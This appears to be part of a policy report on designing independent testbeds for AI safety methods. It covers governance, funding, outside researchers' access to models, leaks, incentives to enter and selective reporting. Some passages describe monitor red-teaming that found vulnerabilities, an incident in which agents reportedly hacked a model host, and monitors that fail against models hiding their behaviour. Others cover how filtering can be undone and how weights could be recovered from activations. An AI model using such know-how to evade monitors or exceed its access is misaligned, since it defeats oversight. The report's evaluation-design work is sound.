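*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how the leading AI developers largely control their own evaluations. The developers decide what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. Drug companies can influence trials in much the same ways. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to issue their findings whether or not they are favourable, and to limit each finding to the system version and use they examined. They also argue that evaluators should not decide which risks deserve regulation. Having a committee choose the faults and record its reasons is consistent with that.

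They also treat separating the payer from the evaluator as a condition of independence. A pooled budget only partly achieves this. The operator no longer depends on any single sponsor, but still depends on the sponsors as a group and may avoid results that would upset them all.

Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company chooses its own auditor. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* welcomes this because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing, but letting companies choose also makes it easy for them to shop around for a friendly auditor. The Cato Institute also notes that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish companies that break public promises. Sponsors of a testbed should therefore sign its neutrality rules publicly.

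### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would break several of these rules, judging by its design so far. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July 2026 proposed a US-led organisation that would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

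Reports conflict about the body because there have been two versions. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes a government-backed version that the Trump administration was considering in July. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that this version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then went ahead with a version without government oversight. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it does not appear to have launched yet.

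As Stan describes the plan, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would not be a testbed for safety methods, but it could become a testbed's most important adopter or one of its sponsors, because a testing standard has to specify which methods count.

The companies would write standards for their own models and certify the auditors who examine them. They would probably also provide most of the standards body's funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying the money would "likely mostly come from industry", which he thinks is necessary to attract good staff and pay for large-scale testing.

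Industry pays for FINRA too, but FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so a member that dislikes a ruling can't just leave. The AI body, as reported, would copy FINRA's funding but lack much of what makes FINRA's members obey. It would have no government oversight, and the companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

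The AI body also compares unfavourably with HEI. HEI's funders are a regulator and an industry with opposing interests, whereas the AI body's three founders are on the same side of most questions about regulation. They are competitors, so Google would presumably object if OpenAI got an easier test, but none of them would have much reason to object if the test were easy for everyone.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. His complaint about who writes the rules and who gets to take part is reasonable, though he competes with these developers and so has an interest in the outcome. Whether such cooperation is legal is a question for competition law.

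The founders could still fix most of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would determine whether the government-backed version worked. The founding documents should show whether company employees can sit on the board, whether the body must publish failures and whether a member can leave after a bad result. If these rules are weak, a testbed could still accept the body's money on the same terms as any other sponsor's, but should not let the body choose the faults or run the tests.

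### Deadlock and timid questions

Copying HEI also has risks. If both sides have to approve the directors, either can block a strong candidate, and the board may end up with mostly uncontroversial members. Its committees may then avoid questions that could offend anyone.

HEI was slow at first. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the institute had taken on 49 projects at an estimated cost of $15 million and completed four of them. Health research takes years, so this is weak evidence of deadlock. But an AI testbed that had finished four tests after six years would be useless, so the founding agreement for a testbed should prevent long arguments. For example, if the sponsors can't agree on a new director within 60 days, the remaining directors could fill the seat.

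Timidity is the more serious risk. The Six Cities dispute is weak evidence that HEI avoided it, because both sides wanted an answer and each could hope to be right. Split funding may work much less well on questions that every sponsor would rather avoid. For example, if no existing monitor could catch a capable model that was trying to hide what it does, neither the developers who rely on such monitors nor a government that had approved their models would want to hear it. A committee could leave monitors untested against such models year after year, even if nobody asked it to.

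An operator could reserve a quarter of its test models for faults that people outside the sponsoring organisations propose, and choose by lottery among the proposals that pass a technical check. Some of these tests would waste money, but the sponsors could not exclude an unwelcome question simply by agreeing among themselves.

### Governments as interested sponsors

Governments have a stake in the results too, because they buy AI systems, use them in military and intelligence work, and want their own companies to succeed. An intelligence agency that learned of a gap in a popular detector might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it against other countries. This is speculation, and TrojAI is some evidence against it, since an intelligence research agency funded the programme and its teams published a great deal. A testbed should still apply its publication rule to government sponsors as strictly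 as to companies.

Politics can also change what a government wants. In the *Fortune* opinion piece *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. A testbed that depended on one government would have a similar weakness, because a new administration could replace the testbed's managers or lose interest in the faults it tests for.

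The Health Effects Institute (HEI) may now be in a difficult position because its design relies on one sponsor wanting stricter rules than the other. The institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as "typically" balanced between the EPA and the motor industry. An EPA grant supported its research plan for 2020 to 2025, but it is unclear how much the EPA is contributing to the plan it has since started for 2025 to 2030. In February 2026 the agency repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, as EPA's *Final Rule* (2026) explains. Those standards are separate from the limits on particles that HEI's research has informed, and the repeal does not show that anyone has interfered with the institute. But if the regulator and the industry both came to want weaker rules, an even split of the funding would no longer balance opposing interests.

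It would be safer for an AI testbed to have more than two kinds of sponsor, such as developers, governments, foundations and perhaps insurers, who lose money when AI systems fail. No single kind should provide more than about a third of the budget, and the government share should come from several countries. The Alignment Project already combines public money from Britain, Canada and Australia.

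## Giving outside researchers access

Outside researchers need permission to enter a method in the testbed and have the operator score it. They also need access to AI models, both to build the method and, later, to find out whether it works on a commercial system. The operator can grant permission to enter the testbed itself, but access to models often depends on a developer, which has secrets to protect and may not welcome unfavorable results.

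Entrants who submit software, as the teams did in TrojAI, don't have to see the test models. An operator can therefore accept entries from a university it knows nothing about, provided it controls what leaves its machines. Developing an entry is the harder problem, because a team that has never worked with a large model's internals will struggle to build a detector for such a model.

### How much access each method needs

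Some methods need *fine-tuning access*, the ability to train the model further, in addition to black-box or white-box access. A company can sell this without handing over the weights by training a private copy on examples the customer uploads.

| Kind of method | Access it needs | What a tester loses with less |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that reads weights or internal activity | White-box | The detector can't run |
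| Detector that retrains the model, like that of Kane and colleagues | Fine-tuning, with control over which weights change | The detector can't run, and ordinary paid fine-tuning may not offer enough control |
| Auditing tool | Black-box for some tools, white-box for others | Any comparison between the two types |
| Monitor | An agent's actions and its written reasoning | Warning signs that appear only in the reasoning |
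| Safety training | Fine-tuning or the weights | Any way to check whether further training undoes the method |
| Misuse filter | Black-box, with the filter on and off | Any way to tell whether the filter or the model refused |

White-box tools helped the agent in *AuditBench* on only one of the four recipes, so an auditor with only chat access may lose fairly little, at least with current tools.

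Limiting outside researchers to questioning a model can greatly weaken their tests of safety training. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes tests of a biology model whose developers had filtered its data, removing dangerous material before training so that the model would never learn it. A little further training on related material restored much of what the filtering was meant to prevent, and some of the knowledge seems to have survived in the model's internal layers despite the filtering. A tester who could only question the model would have judged the filtering more effective.

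As a rule, testers should have at least as much access as the attackers a safety method is supposed to stop. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a safeguard that breaks after a little retraining is weak protection for such a model. The same safeguard might be adequate for a model that outsiders can only send prompts to.

When a closed system doesn't answer a harmful request, an outsider often can't tell whether a filter caught it, the model declined or the website cut off the answer. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points this out and adds that researchers often need a version of the model that stays the same. A company that updates its model halfway through a round would spoil the comparison between entrants.

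### Open models and remote services

The easiest way for outside researchers to get access is to use open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, plant a fault in it and examine its internals, and no company can cancel the project. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, as having no company involvement. Its evaluations of closed models such as GPT-5 were partnerships with the developers. However, open-weight models lag behind the best closed models.

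Open models can also be expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A researcher would need eleven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece just to load it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric spreads this cost by keeping large open models running on shared computers. The service is based at Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation. A researcher uses a laptop to write a short program that specifies which part of the model to read and what to change. The service runs the model with these instructions inserted into its computation and sends back the results. For example, a researcher could record the activity in one layer while the model reads 1,000 prompts, or switch off a group of units and see whether a planted behaviour disappears. Many people can use the same copy of a model, so a university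 without its own cluster can still do white-box research.

A developer could in principle offer a similar service for a closed model, but the readings might give away the weights. Many steps inside a language model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list, *y* = *Wx*. If *x* has *d* entries, a researcher who records *d* independent pairs of *x* and *y* can put them side by side as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and calculate

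*W* = *YX*⁻¹

For a layer 8,000 numbers wide, that takes readings from about 8,000 tokens, or perhaps 6,000 words of text. Rounding the readings would make the answer less exact, but taking more of them would largely correct for that. The company would therefore have to return only summaries, such as a detector's final score, or limit how much raw activity each researcher could take away. A strict limit would rule out some of the methods that most need white-box access.

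### Enclaves and visiting software

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. It could help when a developer won't release its model and an entrant won't release its detector. The two sides first agree on a program that will run the detector on the model and output only a score. The hardware then loads this program and issues a signed certificate containing a fingerprint of the code. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, then sends in its model or detector, encrypted so that only the enclave can open it.

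OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has piloted such an evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The pilot was a proof of concept that used public material in place of a secret model and secret test questions. It showed that the steps work, but it provides little evidence about how much it would cost to run a leading model this way or whether a company's security staff would agree to it.

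Enclaves also require both sides to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have broken protections of this kind before. Enclaves run a fixed program, which suits a detector that takes in a model and returns a probability, but not a human auditor, who decides what to try next after seeing the last result. To score a detector on a commercial model, someone still has to make versions of that model known to be faulty or clean, either inside the enclave or at the developer.

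A simpler option is to send the method to the developer, which runs it on its own computers and reports the results. The weights stay with the developer, and the only large demand is on its engineers' time. But the developer could run the software several times and report the result it liked best, or build test models that suit a favoured entrant. An operator can reduce both risks by choosing the faults itself, having the developer deposit the answer key before the software arrives, and sending someone to watch the runs. The entrant still has to let the developer handle its software, which a small company with one valuable idea may refuse to do.

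### Evaluators inside the company

Outside researchers can also work inside the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

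The last exclusion would be a problem for a testbed, because a white-box detector generally can't run without some knowledge of how the model's layers fit together. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may work with other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the excluded details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR also keeps the team separate from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators are doing.

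Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are better than they might have been, given that Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

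METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the second level see less but have similar publication rights. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report on the dangers its models pose. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Accenture's arrangement was also at an early stage in October, with more limited access than METR's.

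Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that banks don't choose their examiners and can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Regardless of the contract's terms, METR will know that other companies are watching how it treats Anthropic, its first host.

So far, METR has been willing to criticise companies that gave it access. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an earlier Anthropic risk report using non-public material, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. The four companies in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-wide report. However,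 they could leave quietly, and METR concedes that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Two shorter visits come closest to what a testbed does, because they tested safety methods rather than models. In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the companies' defences. This suggests that a few weeks of inside access can reveal a lot about a monitor, but the exercises had different rules, so their results can't show which company's monitor is better. With a testbed, the same visitors could try the same list of attacks at several companies.

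Embedding is expensive for what it covers. A team of six costs $1.8 million a year, at the $300,000 a person assumed in the illustrative budget, and sees only one company. METR (2025) estimated that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment.

### What Anthropic removed from a METR report

Even a reviewer with a lot of access may be unable to show readers the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. But METR's assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found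 most informative. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it described the redacted evidence in general terms.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He also said this project began before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it, so the redactions don't show how the new terms will work in practice.

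McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research on how to speed up AI development, where the commercial secret and the dangerous information are largely the same. It would be much weaker for a test of a safety method, because readers can learn that a detector caught 90% of the planted faults in a company's model without learning how the company trained it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that the company would expand access for outside evaluators. About three weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood examine internal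 records of the hack.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked trade secrets, which he denies. Wang warned that people still at OpenAI would be afraid to work closely with outside groups.

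OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

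These statements can't settle the dispute, because OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, and Korbak says nobody told him. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. The monitoring exercise that METR published on 22 October is some evidence that OpenAI has not cut ties with it completely, although most of the work may have been done earlier. OpenAI had not yet presented its plan for embedding evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

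Whichever account is right, the case shows that the agreement between a testbed's operator and a developer should list in writing what the developer's contacts may share, and that both sides should keep a record of what they hand over. Evaluators learn much of what they know from conversations with staff, and an employee who isn't sure what he may tell them will either say too little or risk his job. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help employees who don't want a manager in the room.

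### Protection for researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company, so they study its models through ordinary accounts. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the models' sensitive flaws. A researcher who tried to make a model produce dangerous output in order to report it could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Companies had already suspended some researchers' accounts without warning.

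Longpre and colleagues argue that the threat distorts research even when companies don't act on it. Some researchers keep their findings to themselves or share them only with friends, and others pick harmless topics over important ones. These observations come from informal discussions among the proposal's writers and their colleagues, who have an obvious interest in more protection, so they don't show how common the problem is. But researchers have a clear reason to be cautious, since one who loses an account may lose several other projects with it.

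They propose two commitments. With a *legal safe harbour*, a company would promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, as long as the researcher avoids harm and follows the company's rules for reporting flaws. With a *technical safe harbour*, it would promise not to suspend the researcher's account. Since a company can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal, it could let trusted universities or non-profits vouch for researchers, or at least offer a clear way to appeal a suspension.

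Companies now offer parts of this. Anthropic has a disclosure policy, an address for reporting safety problems and a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. After checking their organisation, policy compliance and information security, it also lets some users work with models whose output its misuse classifiers don't restrict. This access would be useful for testing filters, because a tester could compare the model's answers with and without one. But the reporting address doesn't commit Anthropic to taking no action against people who report problems, and Anthropic decides who passes the check. Longpre and colleagues had criticised researcher programmes in which the company chooses who gets access, because they tend to favour people with connections there.

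A testbed operator could be the trusted body that vouches for researchers. Before each round, it would give participating companies a list of its hired attackers' and entrants' accounts, with dates and the kinds of attack they will try. The companies would agree in writing not to suspend those accounts or sue over that work. The agreement would not bind prosecutors or other companies, so attackers would still need to stay away from anyone else's systems.

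### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institution can take part in a test and still have little say in it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the documented roles of all ten members of the international network of AI safety institutes in the network's three published joint tests. It distinguishes *design authority*, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the computers, data, money and access to models.

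The institutes that led each of the three tests also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, began by annotating data and moved on to designing tasks. For the 2025 test of AI agents, which Singapore and Britain led, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. The report lists them among its authors. But Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the tests. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

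Adan and colleagues also studied 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Teams that designed an evaluation without controlling the infrastructure were at most partly independent, because someone else could end their access. The researchers count credits from a cloud or AI company as only partial control, since the company can withdraw them, but count a philanthropic grant as full control while it lasts.

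The study relies on published documents, so it would miss work that nobody wrote down. It also can't show that Kenya wanted to run models but couldn't, as Adan and colleagues more or less acknowledge. Dividing the work is often efficient, and a newer institute may prefer to start with what it knows best. But an institute that has never run a test can't easily check the result or repeat the test when a new model comes out. Such an institute could not have caught an error like the one in Singapore's scoring software in the 2024 pilot.

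Open entry to a testbed would not correct this, because some teams would still lack the computers to build anything worth entering. Some of the grant money for entrants should therefore pay for computing that they control. The operator could also give an institute that has so far only supplied tasks the budget and machines to rerun a few methods in each round. The reruns might take longer there at first, but the institute would learn how to run the whole test.

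### What could leak

Wider access increases the risk of leaks, though the damage depends on what leaks. If hidden test models get out, replacing the main set of 431 would cost about $1.1 million at the prices in the illustrative budget and might delay a round, which would be painful but bearable. The theft of a leading commercial model's weights would be worse, because nobody can recall them and whoever has them can strip out the model's safety training.

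The number of people matters as well. Suppose each person with access has a 0.5% chance of causing a leak in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

or about 3% for six people and 63% for 200. Opening a company's weights to every entrant in a testbed would therefore be reckless. Six embedded evaluators add little to the risk, because a large developer already trusts far more of its own employees than that.

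Evaluators can lower the risk further by limiting what each of them knows. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects against careless talk but makes it harder for colleagues to catch one another's mistakes.

It would make sense to restrict access according to how much harm a leak could do. Anyone could download retired test models. Registered entrants could do white-box work on open models through a remote service and have their finished software run on the hidden set. Only a few vetted people would work with a developer's unreleased model, inside the company or through an enclave. Under this arrangement, even an excellent method from an unknown team would reach the most advanced models last. The operator could shorten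 the delay by having its vetted staff run each round's best methods on those models, so the inventors would not need clearance.

Publishing findings can also be dangerous. Wei and colleagues showed that developers of open models can't rely on filtering alone because it can be undone, and attackers can use that finding too. Delaying publication by 90 days, as suggested for ways to fool a monitor, would help, but a developer that has just failed a test has a motive to call everything about it dangerous. The operator and developer should therefore agree before the test on what kinds of information can be redacted, as METR and Anthropic did. They should also let a vetted reviewer from a third organisation read the full version.

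## Competition, trade secrets and the decision to adopt

A developer with a good monitor or detector may decide that entering it in a testbed isn't worthwhile. Rivals might learn how the method works, and the developer can read their published results without taking part. If every large developer reasons this way, the testbed will never include the methods that protect the most widely used models.

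### When staying out pays

Suppose a developer can enter its best method, enter a weaker one, or stay out and use what others reveal. Its rivals all enter their best methods. The values below are assumptions, in millions of dollars.

| | Enter best method | Enter weaker method | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rivals' published results | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Credit and feedback from its own result | +3 | +1 | 0 |
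| Work of preparing the entry | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Secrets lost to rivals | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The developer does best by *free-riding*, or using a shared resource without contributing to it. If its rivals also stay out, every entry in the first row becomes zero, and staying out is still better by the same margin. Every developer then gets nothing, although each would have gained 2 if all had entered their best methods.

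The first row doesn't affect the choice, because the developer gets that benefit whatever it does. A testbed therefore can't attract developers just by making its public results more useful. Entering pays only if

*G* + *X* > *C* + *S*

where *G* is the credit and feedback from the developer's own result, *X* is the value of anything that only entrants receive, *C* is the cost of preparing the entry and *S* is the value of the secrets lost. The operator can change most of these through its rules.

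| Rule | Enter best method | Enter weaker method | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only entrants get the detailed findings, worth 2 of the 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sealed entries cut the secrets lost to 1 for the best method and 0 for the weaker one | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Both of these rules | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Auditors value a good result, so credit for the best method rises to 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

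Sharing the detailed findings only with entrants would backfire if used alone, because it would mostly attract weaker methods. It would also have no effect until some rivals had entered, and it would deprive university researchers of useful information. Giving entrants the details six months early would be a reasonable compromise, as long as everyone sees the scores at the same time. Sealed entries work better because they remove the main reason to hold back a good method.

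A good score could bring a small company with one product its first customers, so *G* may be large enough to outweigh everything else. A large developer has less to gain from a good score and more to fear from a bad one, because people suing it after an accident could use the bad score as evidence that it knew its monitor was weak.

### Private entries at Chatbot Arena

Developers that do enter may try to control which of their results the public sees. This became controversial at Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of their contests.

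*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the study counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

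The site also gave some developers far more data than others. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of all prompts and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model can collect the prompts visitors send it and train on them. Testing more versions brings in more prompts, and Singh and colleagues' share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when they went from one version to three.

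In fine-tuning experiments, raising the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test with prompts similar to Arena's, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

They also submitted two identical copies of a small model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time.

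Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had already questioned the site's operators about unequal treatment. The operators, now called Arena, rejected much of the study. They replied that any developer could test several versions, that their policy had been public since March 2024, and that they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. They also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. They objected to the use of ArenaHard because it has an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so it can't show how human visitors would vote.

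The sharpest disagreement was over how much a developer gains by choosing its best score. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent figures from its simulations: about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 for 20. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and the gain would shrink as new votes came in.

### Why the best of many entries looks too good

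A measured score is the entry's true quality plus some luck. Suppose ten entries are equally good and the luck follows a normal distribution. The best score is less than *z* standard deviations above the true level only if all ten scores are, and the probability of that is

Φ(*z*)¹⁰

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. This probability is one half when Φ(*z*) is 0.933, which makes *z* about 1.5. So half the time, the best of ten equally good entries scores more than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. The average excess is slightly higher, at 1.54.

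The next table applies this to a detector that truly catches 80% of faults. With 100 faulty models in the test, its score has a standard deviation of four percentage points.

| Entries tested | Average excess of the best (standard deviations) | Detection rate the developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 89% |

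These figures assume that luck affects each entry independently. Ten versions of one detector, run on the same models, would share much of their luck. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would average about 84% instead of 86%.

The same arithmetic partly settles the dispute over Chatbot Arena. Arena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 versions implies a standard deviation of about five points, which is plausible after 3,000 votes. Cohere's identical copies had wider margins of error, about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would gain about 16 points. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would need a standard deviation of about 27, which is more than luck alone seems to produce.

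*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal of the simulation, similarly objects that the researchers chose the spread of scores themselves and that this choice determined the result. Some of the spread between real versions comes from differences in quality, and a developer that picks the better version has made a real improvement, as Arena argues. Singh and colleagues were therefore right about the direction of the bias but probably overstated its size. Even 16 points would be unfair to a developer that submitted only once and could decide a close ranking.

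### Limited entries and a fresh final test

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has accepted only part of this. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of 30 April, still lets developers test several unreleased versions and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one of them, that version's score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues found 205 models that had almost disappeared from the contests, although Arena had officially retired only 47.

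A testbed for safety methods should have stricter rules, because a lucky result could persuade an adopter to rely on a poor detector. Limiting each developer to three scored entries per round would help. If each entry independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one pass is 40% with ten entries and 14% with three. The limit has to cover a developer's subsidiaries and contractors, or it would be easy to avoid.

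Publishing every result lets readers allow for luck, though it doesn't reduce it. They might reasonably put less trust in a score of 83% if they see that the same developer's other two entries scored 78% and 79%.

The most effective rule is to retest the chosen entry once on fresh models, where any luck in the first test won't carry over. The operator should publish the second score as the official result, without averaging it with the first. If the first score is 86% and the second is 80%, an average of 83% would keep half the exaggeration. A final test with 100 new faulty models would cost about $250,000 at the prices in the illustrative budget, so the operator might reserve it for methods that are close to passing.

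Developers still have a good reason to try unfinished versions in private. An operator could give each developer the same number of runs on a practice set that it never uses for scoring. It should also require entrants to state in writing whether the method they submit is the one they use themselves. Arena has a similar rule for models with early public access. The developer must confirm that the version on the site is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ.

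### Testing a method without giving it away

With sealed submissions, only the operator receives the entrant's software, as in TrojAI. The operator keeps a copy for retests. Rivals see the score and a short description of what the method is for, what access it needs and how much computing it uses.

Complete secrecy would be a mistake, though. A detector could score well by recognising some quirk in how the operator builds its test models, and nobody would notice without looking at the code. Two or three of the operator's staff, bound by a confidentiality agreement, should inspect the code of any method that passes.

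The operator can also publish the score on time but hold back the full description of the method for a year, which gives the inventor time to apply for a patent. In much of the world, an inventor who describes an invention publicly before applying loses the right to a patent, while the United States allows a year after the disclosure to apply. An inventor who wants protection everywhere should therefore apply before the description comes out. A patent eventually makes the method public but lets its owner charge others for using it or refuse them permission. A trade secret needs no registration but lasts only as long as nobody else discovers it.

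A developer could win a round and then refuse to let its rivals use the method. To prevent this, entrants could agree beforehand that if their method passes, they will license it to all developers on the same reasonable terms and let auditors use it for testing free of charge. Stricter terms might discourage entrants from submitting their best methods. The hurricane testbed could put accepted code in the public domain because it had paid for the work and most of the researchers had no product to protect.

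Fourteen American chipmakers founded the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 to develop better manufacturing techniques together, with the federal government paying about half the cost. But the members saw their own techniques as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to reveal them, so the consortium turned to working with their equipment suppliers. It tested new machines, helped suppliers improve them and set common standards. This work addressed the members' shared need for reliable machines without requiring them to explain how they used them.

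The American chip industry recovered in the following years, but economists disagree about how much SEMATECH contributed. The members' choices about what to share are more useful evidence for a testbed. AI developers may be willing to pool test models, known attacks and scoring software, much as the chipmakers pooled their testing of equipment. They will probably refuse to share how they train their models, and a testbed shouldn't depend on their doing so. Safety methods fall somewhere in between. A detector resembles a machine that everyone can buy, but a safety training method may reveal a lot about how its developer builds models.

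### What antitrust law allows

Competitors that work together on safety also have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and plain limits on output, as illegal without examining their effects. Courts judge agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The law firm contrasts a joint promise to slow down development with a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. A testbed is much closer to the joint investment.

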